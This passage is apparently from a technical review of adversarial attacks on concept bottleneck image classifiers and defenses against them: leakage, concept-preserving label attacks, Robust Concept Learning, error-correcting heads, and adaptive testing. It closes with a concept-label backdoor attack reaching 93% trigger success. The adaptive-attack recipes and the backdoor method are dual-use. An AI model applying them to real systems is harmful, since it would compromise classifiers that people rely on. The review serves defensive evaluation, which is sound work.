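A CEM has a less obvious side channel. For each concept it produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", mixes them according to the concept's probability, and passes the mixture to the head. Training compares only the probability with the concept label, so the vectors can carry almost any other information. With 16 numbers per vector, the head would receive 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts. Parisini and colleagues note that a CEM trained on CUB keeps essentially the same accuracy when researchers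 remove up to 90% of the concepts. In the robot tests, a simple classifier trained on the CEM's foot vectors could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, even though no concept on the list described those foot types.

### Changing the label while the concepts stay the same

Opsahl and Antun designed an attack that changes a CBM's answer without changing any of its concept predictions. It adds a step to PGD:

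1. Take an ordinary PGD step toward a wrong label, keeping the image inside the allowed box.
2. Check whether any concept prediction is close to flipping.
3. If so, find the pixels whose changes push that concept toward flipping, and cancel or partly reverse those changes.
4. Repeat from step 1.

Sinha and colleagues did the reverse, corrupting the concepts while keeping the label fixed. In the attack described here, the answer changes, but a person who checks the concept list finds the same description as before.

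| Dataset | New attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Drawn shapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Drawn shapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Each percentage is the share of test images whose label changed while every concept prediction stayed the same. The PGD column therefore leaves out images on which PGD changed both the label and a concept prediction, so it is not PGD's overall success rate.

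The attack succeeded most often on CUB, but the model there was weak. Even without an attack, it got 15 or more concepts wrong on about half of the test images, which Opsahl and Antun compare to random guessing. The models trained on the drawn shapes learned their concepts well, so the lower figures there are better evidence about a working CBM. Even in those models, an attacker can change between a quarter and a third of the answers without changing any concept in the list.

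This attack works only if the head receives soft values, but it doesn't require those values to leak extra information. A score can also fall because the predictor has become less certain, and this may change the label even if the score carried no extra information on natural images. Leakage probably makes the attack more effective by training the head to rely on small differences, as in the example of the gulls and bats.

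That last step is an inference. Opsahl and Antun attacked a plain CBM on each dataset and did not compare models with more and less leakage. Researchers have shown that labels can change while the concepts stay fixed, and that leakier models respond worse to corrections. Rasheed and colleagues measured lower robustness under joint training, but leakage is only a proposed explanation. The danger of side channels follows from the architecture, but Opsahl and Antun did not attack their own skip-connection models. The most direct evidence may concern tampering with training. Parisini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues in which leakage made it easier to plant a hidden trigger in the model.

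### Closing the leaks

A designer can start by checking whether the concept list contains enough information to predict the label. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If even the most flexible head does poorly, the list is missing information the task needs, and a soft model will tend to encode that information in its concept scores. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of their 15 comparisons. A head that is too simple for the task has a similar effect, because the concept scores must then encode what the head cannot compute. Using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

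Raising the concept weight $\lambda$ in joint training also reduced leakage, but the leakage leveled off above zero, and the models began to learn the label task poorly once $\lambda$ reached about 10. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, which counts against the common practice of feeding raw scores to the head.

**Hard concepts** are the simplest remedy. Rounding removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.95, and Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL scores close to zero for hard CBMs. But the heads of those CBMs were also trained on true concept labels, so rounding alone may not fully explain the low scores. Makonnen and colleagues note that hard concepts can still leak, although less. Suppose the predictor misses the wings on 30% of bats but never on gulls. A head trained on rounded *predictions* can learn that "no wings" means "bat". A head trained on the true labels can't learn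 this, because those labels mark every bat as having wings.

Rounding lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and it also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a task in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two classes, so uncertainty is a clue to the label. A hard model, which rounds its concept predictions, scored 51.9%. They raised this to 95.2% by using Monte Carlo dropout to run the predictor many times with random parts switched off, then rounding each result and averaging them. On a task with an uninformative concept, the same method stayed at chance (49.7%), so it didn't bring the leak back. Averaging the results without rounding them did bring it back, raising accuracy to 83.7%. Even with rounding, the average still gives the head a graded value, so an attacker may be able to shift it without changing the value that most runs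 round to.

**Minimality objectives** penalize a concept score for containing anything besides its concept. Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary CBM training never asks for this. It requires each score $z_j$ to predict its concept $c_j$, but the score would also pass that test if it encoded the entire image. Their Minimal CBM minimizes

$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big),$$

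where the last term measures how far the score for a particular image strays from what the concept alone would predict. For yes-or-no concepts, it amounts to the squared distance between the raw score and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".

In the wing example, the probabilities 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to raw scores of 2.20 and 2.94. The penalty pulls both toward 3, which closes the gap. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. With that much noise, even the best possible head could tell gulls from bats only 65% of the time using the original gap of about 0.75.

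On the computer-generated scenes, the Minimal CBM removed all measurable information about the irrelevant factors, even with the weakest penalty. It was less effective on real photographs. With the strongest penalty, the concept layer still removed 2.4% of the uncertainty about off-list attributes on CUB, down from 3.8%, and 17.6% on CIFAR-10, down from 18.5%. This penalty also lowered species accuracy on CUB from 77.6% to 73.5%, although a weak penalty did not reduce it. Almudévar and colleagues see the drop in accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. They did not test the Minimal CBM against attacks, and since the penalty is an average over training images, it does not limit how far an attacked image can push a score.

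### The case for keeping some leakage

Removing all leakage can make a model too inaccurate to use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and that a model without leakage can't recover the information they omit. For instance, a list of animal features without "scales" makes reptiles hard to recognize. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a CBM with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a Hybrid CBM with the same concepts and 500 free units identified 73.3%.

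Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign, contrary to the usual objection that a leaky model stops using its concepts properly, so that correcting them no longer helps. For leakage to be benign, the extra units must hold the label information that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and information about each concept must stay in that concept's own part of the representation (localization). To encourage this, he adds a training loss that measures label error after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values.

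The Hybrid CBM trained this way became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. It also used them much as the low-leakage model did. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points shared about 4.5, while a Hybrid CBM trained without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

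This argument for leakage is strong for a model meant to explain its answers and accept corrections, but much weaker for one meant to resist attacks. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcut learning, in which a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data, is a legitimate safety concern. He considers it a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to rebut it. But a defender uses a concept bottleneck to avoid such general problems. The Hybrid CBM's extra 26 points of accuracy depend on 500 units that no concept constrains, and a pixel attack could target those units.

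*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. In its construction, the predictor gets a concept wrong with probability $p$, and the shortfall in sufficiency shrinks toward zero as $p$ does. Correcting the concept while leaving the free units unchanged only moves the model's errors to other inputs, where the loss can be higher. The harm has no upper limit because the proof uses squared error. In classification, the error rate could rise to at most 100%.

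People usually correct a few concepts rather than all, but the loss proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga covers only the case in which every concept is right. Verghese and colleagues found that this loss did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. They added a penalty for corrections that increase the label error at any step, and the two losses together made harmful corrections much rarer and milder without reducing accuracy. Both losses govern what happens when a person changes a concept value, but they don't restrict what an attacker can do to the free units by changing pixels.

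## Making the concept predictor and the label head tolerate errors

Closing the leaks does not help when an attack causes errors in the concept predictor. If faint noise changes the predicted color of a no-entry sign from red to blue, even a leak-free head receives a false description. A designer can train the predictor to resist such noise, or choose a head that still gives the right label when a few concepts are wrong.

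### Attacks that change the concepts and keep the label

The attacks by Sinha and colleagues, which corrupt the concepts but keep the label, come in three forms:

- An erasure attack removes a concept that the model had detected, such as "black wing".
- An introduction attack adds concepts that the model had not detected.
- A confounding attack does both at once.

Each attack takes small gradient steps on the pixels, as PGD does. One term of its loss raises or lowers the predicted scores of the targeted concepts, and another keeps the original label's score from falling. The attack stops when it reaches the pixel limit, runs out of steps or changes the label.

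The tests used 500 random images from each dataset, minus any that the model mislabeled or described badly. These are the results on CUB, where RCL stands for the defense described below:

| Training | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced | Overlap after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint with RCL | 32% | 13% | 0.49 |
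| Hybrid with RCL | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |

The second column shows the number of new concepts as a share of those originally detected. The overlap is the number of concepts on both the old and new lists, divided by the number on at least one of them. If each list has 12 concepts, an overlap of 0.20 means they share 4, and 0.54 means they share about 8. An attack whose loss function did not include the concepts erased only 1% of them in the joint model, so an ordinary robustness test would not have revealed the problem.

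Erasure worked best against joint training on all three datasets. The gap was widest on handwritten digits, at 67% for joint training and 44% for sequential training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training ties the concepts to accidental patterns that predict the label, which an attacker can disturb. The evidence is weaker on CUB, because the 10-point gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs (7 points for the joint model and 4 for the sequential one). The sequential model did worse under the confounding attack on knee x-rays, where its concept values moved by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.57 for the joint model.

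The label head can also contribute to a high erasure rate. The attack has to keep the label unchanged, which is easier if the head hardly uses the erased concept. Joint training can produce heads that rely on leaked information, which may explain some of the joint model's 66% erasure rate.

### Robust Concept Learning

Robust Concept Learning (RCL), the defense that Sinha and colleagues propose, is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. Each round of training has three steps:

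1. Change the training images slightly, within a pixel limit, to make the concept loss as large as possible.
2. Compute the concept loss on the changed images, using their original concept labels.
3. Adjust the model to reduce a weighted sum of this loss, the ordinary concept loss and the label loss.

The attack in step 1 is simpler than the three above because it tries to make any concept wrong, without trying to keep the label unchanged. RCL works best against erasure with a hybrid schedule, in which only the concept predictor learns during the first half of training and the whole model learns during the second. The schedule alone did little, with an erasure rate of 59%, but adding the attacked images reduced the rate to 23%.

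Erasure also increased less with RCL as the limit grew. When Sinha and colleagues raised the limit on CUB from 0.2 to 0.5, erasure rose from 65% to 99% against the joint model, but only from 23% to 36% against the model trained with RCL.

The size of these limits is unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels, which would be plainly visible. But the erasure attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could not have moved a pixel by more than 0.1, and raising the limit further should have made no difference. The comparison between models is still informative, but the figures do not show how RCL would perform at the common limit of 8/255.

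On knee x-rays, adding RCL to the hybrid schedule cut erasure from 54% to 1%, and erasure stayed at 1% when the limit doubled. A larger limit normally makes an attack stronger, so misleading gradients may explain part of this success. Sinha and colleagues did not try an attack that works without gradients.

These experiments also don't show that RCL protects the label, because every attack kept the label fixed. The paper's text describes RCL as using a concept loss on the changed images, but its pseudocode computes a label loss on them. Anyone reimplementing the method should test both versions, since a model can learn to keep its label prediction stable under attack without keeping its concept predictions stable.

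### Matching an image to the closest class description

Later work extended these attacks to zero-shot classifiers, which use a different kind of label head. These classifiers must recognize classes missing from their training images, using only a list of each class's attributes, such as "horse-like" and "stripes" for a zebra. They predict an image's attributes and pick the class whose list matches most closely. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such models on images of birds, other animals and scenes.

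Attacks that had to keep the label soon stopped increasing the concept error. On the animal photographs, five steps raised one model's squared concept error from 1.60 to 2.21, and ten steps raised it to 2.20. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, since the label depends on the whole list of attributes and the attack cannot change them much before another class becomes the closest match.

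The same dependence is a weakness when the attacker wants to change the label. Five steps of PGD reduced one model's accuracy on unseen bird species from 79.4% to zero, and all three models fell to 0.1% or less on all three datasets. Picking the closest description can therefore help only if the descriptions are far apart and the attack cannot corrupt many attributes at once.

### Correcting wrong attributes with a code

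Chen and Zhao design a label head based on those two conditions. Their robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) works like an error-correcting code, which lets a phone recover a message from a noisy signal. The sender uses only a few of the possible messages, called codewords, chosen so that any two differ in many places. If noise changes one symbol, the receiver can still identify the closest codeword.

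In RNPC, the codewords are the attribute combinations that occur in the data. Let $d$ be the smallest number of attributes in which two codewords of different classes differ. The model can then correct up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes, because a description with that few errors is still closer to its own class than to any other.

Take three signs: no entry (red, circle, slash), one way (blue, rectangle, arrow) and warning (white, triangle, exclamation mark). Any two differ in all three attributes, so $d = 3$ and $r = 1$. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted attributes of a no-entry sign.

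| Predicted attributes | Differences from no entry | Differences from one way | Differences from warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, circle, slash | 1 | 2 | 3 | Corrected to "no entry" |
| Blue, rectangle, slash | 2 | 1 | 3 | Wrongly "corrected" to "one way" |
| Blue, triangle, slash | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not within one error of any sign |

One wrong attribute does no harm, but two can lead to the wrong sign.

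This kind of head can also help with the crow painted white, a case that better concept prediction cannot fix. It could still name the species if crows differ from every other species in at least three attributes. However, if a person corrects a single attribute of a clean description, the head treats the correction as an error too and keeps its answer.

### Adding up probabilities by class

RNPC does not round the attributes before correcting them. It works with probabilities, as does the uncorrected model it builds on, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC). In both, a neural network predicts a probability for every value of every attribute. The head is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that has learned how often attributes and classes occur together. For any combination of attributes $a$, it can compute the probability of each class, $P(y \mid a)$. NPC averages these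 over all combinations:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x).$$

Suppose an attack on the no-entry sign changes the predicted color to 0.9 blue and 0.1 red. The shape is still 0.9 circle and 0.1 rectangle, and the symbol is still 0.9 slash and 0.1 arrow. The combination (blue, circle, slash) then has a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.73$. No sign in the data has this combination, so the circuit has little basis for assigning it a class. If the circuit gives "no entry" 30% and "one way" 70%, NPC will answer "one way", whatever class probabilities the circuit gives the other combinations.

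RNPC instead adds up the probability around each class. Let $V_t$ be the codewords of class $t$, and let $N(t, r)$ contain those codewords plus every unlisted combination within $r$ errors of one. The score of class $y$ is

$$\Phi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} P\big(a \in N(t,r) \mid x\big) \sum_{a \in V_t} P(y \mid a),$$

which the model then rescales so that the scores sum to 1. Chen and Zhao call this class-wise integration. The circuit has to judge only real codewords, and a near miss counts toward the class it is closest to. In the example, "no entry" gets 0.83 and "one way" 0.17. If the attack also makes the shape 0.9 rectangle, the two scores swap and the model is confidently wrong.

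Because the scores use probabilities, an attacker has to push two attributes well past 0.5. If "red" and "circle" both fell to 0.4 while "slash" stayed at 1, rounding would give two wrong attributes. But the chance that both are wrong is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so "no entry" would still have the highest score, 0.64.

Even without correction, NPC has an advantage over a linear head. Chen and Zhao prove that an attack cannot move NPC's class probabilities further than it moves the probabilities of the attribute combinations. The proof uses only the fact that the class probabilities for each combination sum to 1, so the bound would also hold if a simple lookup table replaced the circuit. A linear head has no such limit, since large weights can magnify small shifts. As a remedy, Sridhar proposes SPECTRA, a training term meant to increase the smallest concept shift that changes the label.

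### How well the correction works

The clearest test used the MNIST-Add5 dataset, in which each image shows five handwritten digits in a row. The digits are the attributes, and the label is their sum. Chen and Zhao attacked one digit at a time with 50 steps of PGD. At the largest limit, 0.11 (about 28 brightness levels), the attack reduced accuracy on the attacked digit to almost zero. RNPC still got more than 80% of the sums right, whereas NPC got fewer than 40%. On clean images, both scored above 99%.

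The dataset suits the method extremely well. Five digits can form 100,000 combinations, but Chen and Zhao generated images from only ten, chosen so that any two differ in every position. Each digit therefore appears only once in each position, so any one digit in an image determines the other four and their sum. With $d = 5$, the model can correct two wrong digits. If all 100,000 combinations were possible, changing one digit would usually give another valid combination with a different sum, and the model could not detect the error.

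RNPC's lead was largest when the number of attacked digits stayed within the radius. With two of the five digits attacked, it was 37 points ahead of the best alternative, and its lead tended to shrink when more were attacked. On synthetic faces with eight attributes and a radius of 1, RNPC and NPC did about equally well, and both were highly robust.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on the five-digit images. Robust accuracy was highest at the calculated value of 2. At a radius of 5, every unlisted combination lies in the neighborhood of every class, so the image no longer affects the answer. The model then had 29.9% accuracy with or without an attack. Because a model can be perfectly stable and still be useless, stability needs to be reported together with accuracy.

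### When an attack on one attribute spreads

A code corrects more errors when they are spread across images than when they occur in the same images. Suppose each of three attributes is wrong in 10% of images. If the errors are independent, two or more attributes are wrong in only 2.8% of images, and a code with $r = 1$ corrects the errors in the other images. If the three attributes are always wrong together, the code corrects nothing and the error rate stays at 10%.

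Pixel attacks tend to produce clustered errors, as in the traffic-sign tests described earlier. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation. Their set of German traffic signs, GTSRB-Sub, has $d = 3$ and so a radius of 1, which two wrong attributes exceed. RNPC did no better than NPC on these signs, and both models' lead over an ordinary CBM shrank as the attack grew stronger.

The same problem seems to occur with the five-digit images. RNPC lost accuracy when Chen and Zhao attacked one digit, even though one wrong digit is well within a radius of 2, so the attack must have changed the predictions for other digits too. The dataset may encourage this because each digit determines the rest, so a network trained to read the first digit can learn to use the pixels of the fifth.

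Chen and Zhao trained the predictor adversarially, attacking one randomly chosen attribute in each round and training on both the attacked and the clean images. Attacks on one traffic-sign attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC became more robust. Chen and Zhao report this training only for NPC and RNPC, so these models' lead over the other CBMs in this test may come from the training and not from the circuit. Still, the result suggests combining the two approaches, so that a hardened predictor makes few errors and the code corrects those that remain.

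### What the theorem assumes

Chen and Zhao also support RNPC with a theorem about how far an attack can move the class probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). The theorem depends on two assumptions.

- The attribute predictor is random and satisfies $\epsilon$-differential privacy. Here this means that no pixel change within the attack limit can multiply or divide the probability of any attribute value by more than $e^{\epsilon}$.
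- Given the image, the attributes are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

With $K$ attributes that have $|A_1|, \dots, |A_K|$ possible values, and with $\alpha = e^{K\epsilon} - 1$, the theorem gives these upper limits on the change:

$$\text{NPC:}\;\; \frac{|A_1|\cdots|A_K|}{2}\,\alpha, \qquad \text{RNPC:}\;\; \alpha.$$

NPC's limit is vastly larger, but a higher upper limit does not mean that the actual change is larger. It is also higher than it needs to be. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a combination $a$ can change by at most $\alpha P(a \mid x)$. For NPC, the total change is therefore at most

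$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \alpha\, P(a \mid x) = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

which is half of RNPC's limit. The theorem thus gives no reason to prefer RNPC, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

The limits are also too loose to guarantee anything at realistic settings. Chen and Zhao use $\epsilon = 0.5$ in an experiment. With five attributes, this gives a limit of $\alpha = 11.2$ on a change that can never exceed 1. For $\alpha$ to be below 1, $\epsilon$ would have to be under 0.14.

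Differential privacy is the assumption that fails most clearly in practice. The main experiments used ordinary attribute predictors, which are not random and have no such guarantee. In a separate test, Chen and Zhao added random noise to the images and averaged the predictions over 20 noisy copies, much as randomized smoothing does. RNPC still outperformed NPC, but robust accuracy generally fell for both. Against an attack with an $\ell_2$ length of 3, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 18.6 per pixel, which is more than 18 times the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

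The model treats the attributes as independent by multiplying their separate probabilities, but in real signs the attributes can depend on each other. If glare makes it hard to tell whether a sign is "no entry" or "one way", the only real possibilities are (red, circle, slash) and (blue, rectangle, arrow). The model also gives probability to mixtures such as (blue, circle, slash), which no sign has. Chen and Zhao suggest predicting all the attributes jointly, which requires a larger model.

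### Classes that differ in only one attribute

The main limit on RNPC is $d$, the minimum distance between any two classes. Chen and Zhao selected the attribute combinations in all four of their datasets so that $d$ would be at least 3. In the full traffic-sign dataset, $d$ is 1, so the radius is 0 and RNPC cannot correct any errors. A single pair of similar classes is enough to cause this.

To reach a distance of 3, they selected 29 types of sign and merged them into four broad classes. All eight speed limits, from 20 to 120, became one class. An attack that turns a 30 sign into a 120 sign would therefore not count as an error in their test, although it would be a real error for a driver.

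One proposed remedy is to repeat an attribute in the annotations. Two classes described as (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ in one place, but if the second attribute appears twice, they become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and differ in two. This probably adds little protection, because the copies depend on the same part of the image, so noise that changes one is likely to change the other.

New attributes are more promising if they rely on different evidence. Two speed-limit signs differ only in the number, so an accurate list of their colors and shapes cannot separate them. A designer could add attributes from outside the sign, such as the type of road, but someone has to annotate them, and they are only useful if they reliably differ between the two classes. The distance between classes is easy to calculate from the attribute table, so a designer can find out before any training which pairs the code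 will not protect.

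## Attacking the finished defense

PGD and the other standard attacks were designed for ordinary networks and can fail on a CBM even when the model is easy to fool. A finished defense therefore also needs testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense, including its concept list, its weights and any rounding or noise.

### An order for the tests

For an image classifier, a tester can proceed in this order:

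1. Attack the whole model, from the label back through the head and the concept predictor to the pixels. An attack on the head alone ignores whether any image can produce the required concept values. An attack on the predictor alone misses labels that change without any concept being wrong.
2. Attack the label and the concepts separately.
3. Check that the gradients are informative, using many random starts and more than one loss.
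4. Add attacks that do not use gradients.
5. Raise the attack limit until accuracy falls to zero. If it never does, the attack is at fault, because a large enough limit lets the attacker erase the picture.

Step 2 needs at least three attacks. Plain PGD targets the label and ignores the concepts, the attacks by Sinha and colleagues corrupt the concepts while keeping the label, and the attack by Opsahl and Antun changes the label while keeping the concepts. An attacker can also target a rule that connects several concepts. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes attacks that alter an image to make a network satisfy such a rule more or less strongly. In the study, networks retrained on the altered images were then tested on images from attacks they had not trained on. A designer who hardens a CBM against one attack should likewise test it against others.

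Square Attack is a common choice for step 4. It recolors random squares of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss, so it needs only the model's outputs. A tester can also use adversarial images made against an ordinary network with the same backbone. If these images fool the CBM more often than images made with the CBM's own gradients, those gradients are misleading.

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose PGD fools the model on 50 of 100 images, and borrowed images fool it on 40, including 10 that survived PGD. Robust accuracy is then 40%, compared with 50% under PGD alone and 60% under the borrowed images alone.

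### How a gradient can mislead

A concept bottleneck can easily mask its gradients. Rounding a concept to present or absent produces a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. PGD therefore gets no direction to move in, even if the concept's score is just above the threshold. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but replace it with a smooth curve when computing the gradient.

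Soft concepts can cause the same problem. A raw score of 20 becomes a probability of about 0.999999998. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the computed slope, $p(1-p)$, is zero. The attacker can avoid this by optimizing the raw score instead of the probability. If the defense adds random noise, as the Minimal CBM does, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

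Information-bottleneck networks are the main warning from the past. Misleading gradients probably inflated their early robustness results, and *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* found several signs of this problem.

On handwritten digits, the researchers ran a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. That is enough to turn every image a uniform gray, so a classifier with ten classes should classify no more than 10% correctly. Some bottleneck networks scored higher, so the gradient was not leading to the strongest attack. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.2, accuracy depended on the number of random starts and fell to zero with enough of them.

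The CIFAR-10 tests showed that 20 steps of PGD was too weak an attack. Against this attack, some ordinary networks with no defense scored higher than the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network. The researchers then combined three stronger attacks, each with 100 to 200 steps and five to ten restarts. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to zero. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied widely between training runs, and the best kept 15.8%.

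Plots of the loss around individual test images help explain this. The surface was mostly flat, with little slope for an attack to follow, especially when the attack used cross-entropy, the standard training loss. The APGD attack in *Interpretable but Fragile* used only that loss, so the CBM's lead under the paper's latent-space attack could shrink if someone repeated the test with other losses.

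The study leaves open whether information bottlenecks provide a small real benefit. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, and all the attacks here used gradients, so the best network's true robustness may be below 15.8%.

A small artificial task in the same study shows that compression may not remove the fragile evidence. The sign of one feature, which ranged from −10 to 10, always matched the label. The sign of a second feature, which ranged from −1 to 1, matched it only 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would pass on a single bit, the sign of the first feature. The trained network used both features, so shifting the second by 1 was enough to reduce the network's accuracy.

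### Aiming at a sparse-coding filter

A filter that rebuilds an image from concepts also has misleading gradients. A concept's weight stays at zero until the concept's match with the residual exceeds the penalty $\lambda$, so its gradient is zero below that point. An attacker who wants to add "white fur" to the code of a brown dog therefore gets no useful gradient from the code itself. The attacker should instead raise the match between "white fur" and the residual until it passes $\lambda$, then follow the ordinary gradient.

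In the earlier three-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the match for white fur starts at 0.12. A snow edit adds white fur to the code only once it is longer than about 0.17. An attacker who can choose any direction needs a shift of just over 0.1, along (0, 1, 0), the part of "white fur" that does not overlap with "floppy ears". Making white fur outweigh floppy ears takes a snow edit of 0.67, but only 0.36 in the best direction for that goal, a different direction that also weakens the evidence for the ears.

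An adaptive attacker using semantic edits against such a filter would therefore look for edits that overlap with the relevant concepts. The attacker could generate many realistic edits, such as snow, frost, pale light or a white blanket, rank them by how far each moves the code toward another class, and refine the best ones. An attacker limited to faint noise would search for pixel changes that move CLIP's vector in the same direction.

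It is unclear whether anyone has run this attack on a sparse-coding filter. Tests with a fixed set of edits are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against it, because most of those edits may happen to miss the dictionary. SSCD's advantage against semantic attacks would be much stronger evidence if it persisted against edits chosen with knowledge of its dictionary.

Defenses that switch on only when an input looks suspicious need a similar test. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* describes a version of its defense that suppresses a text-reading component only when its activity exceeds a threshold, set at the normal level for clean images. This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy on clean images. An attacker who knows the thresholds could look for wording, lettering or placement that keeps every component's activity just below its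 threshold.

### Auditing SPECTRA

SPECTRA, the training method proposed by Sridhar, claims a very large gain in robustness, and simple geometry is enough to check it. The claim concerns the concept-space attack described earlier, which shifts the concept values just far enough to change the label. If the true class $y$ leads each wrong class $t$ by a margin $m_t$, the shortest such shift for an image has length

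$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{m_t}{\|w_t - w_y\|}.$$

SPECTRA adds a stability penalty to the usual concept and label losses:

$$L = L_C + L_Y + \lambda_s L_S, \qquad L_S = -\log(1 + \rho^2).$$

A longer shift makes $L_S$ more negative, so training favors models whose concept values would have to move further before the label changes. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raised the required shift from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. These are some of the results behind that claim:

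| Penalty weight $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The two halves of the claim come from different settings. With a shift of 4,249, accuracy is 10.6 points below the baseline. The small loss matches $\lambda_s = 0.083$, the setting Sridhar recommends, where the shift is 14.3 and accuracy falls by 2.0 points. Even that loss may be smaller than the chance differences between training runs, since a penalty of only 0.004 raised accuracy by 5.1 points.

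The average shift of 4,249 is also impossible. The model's 312 concept values all lie between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. An average of 4,249 means that at least one image needed a shift longer than 17.7 to change its label. But then no set of values within the allowed range could produce a different label, and the head would give the same answer for every bird. With 15 species, it would be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

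The recommended setting fails a stricter version of this check. If the model correctly assigns two images to different species, the straight line between their concept values is at most 17.7 long and must leave one species' region and enter the other's. The shortest label-changing shifts for the two images therefore add up to at most 17.7, an average of at most 8.8. The correctly labeled images are spread over 15 species, so they can all be paired this way, and the average shortest shift across them is also at most 8.8.

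That leaves the 29.8% of images that the model mislabels. The reported shift is the reciprocal of the paper's "attackability" score, which averages $1/\rho$ over the images. Even if no shift could affect the mislabeled images, so that they added nothing to that average, the reported shift could be at most $8.8/0.702$, or about 12.6, but the paper reports 14.3.

Neither figure can therefore measure the shortest shift that changes the label. This may be because the attack algorithm, by default, returns a shift that makes the chosen wrong class beat all 14 others by the same tiny margin. An attacker only needs one wrong class to overtake the true one, so this shift can be much longer than necessary.

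One weakness of the penalty is that $\rho$ can grow without limit as the weights $w_t$ and $w_y$ become more alike, because its denominator approaches zero. A head that ignored the concepts and always gave the same answer would need an infinite shift to change its answer. The drop to 46.0% accuracy at the largest penalty is consistent with a move toward such a head.

Sridhar also argues that a longer concept shift guarantees a larger change to the pixels. The earlier lower bound on that change, $\|\delta\|/L$, is correct, but SPECTRA trains the concept predictor along with the head, which can also change $L$, the most that the predictor can magnify a pixel change. If the required shift and $L$ both double, the bound stays the same.

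The paper's stronger theorem, that a longer concept shift always needs a larger pixel change than a shorter one, is false. Suppose a pixel change of 1 can move "striped wing" by 1 or "curved beak" by 25. Moving the wing value by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.5, but moving the beak value by 1 takes only 0.04.

The only pixel-level evidence is two example images. PGD with a limit of 0.1 changed the baseline's answer for a black-footed albatross, and noise with a limit of 0.4 changed it for a sooty albatross. SPECTRA's answers stayed the same. Two images cannot establish robust accuracy, and PGD may have failed because of misleading gradients. Pushing concept values toward 0 and 1 increases the shift an attack needs, but it also flattens the slope that PGD relies on. SPECTRA may still make the label head sturdier, but establishing that would require a pixel attack on the whole model, with the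 checks above.

### Backdoors in the concept labels

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, then gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in the concept labels and leave the training photographs unchanged.

The stronger attack, CAT+, selects 20 of 116 bird concepts and a value for each, choosing those it can tie closely to a target species. These values form the trigger. The attack writes them into the concept labels of some training images and changes the species label to the target. With 10% of the training data altered, writing the trigger directly into the concept values at test time made the model predict the target for 93.01% of birds of other species. Triggers made from randomly chosen concepts reached only 5.78%.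 Accuracy without the trigger fell from 80.70% to 75.53%.

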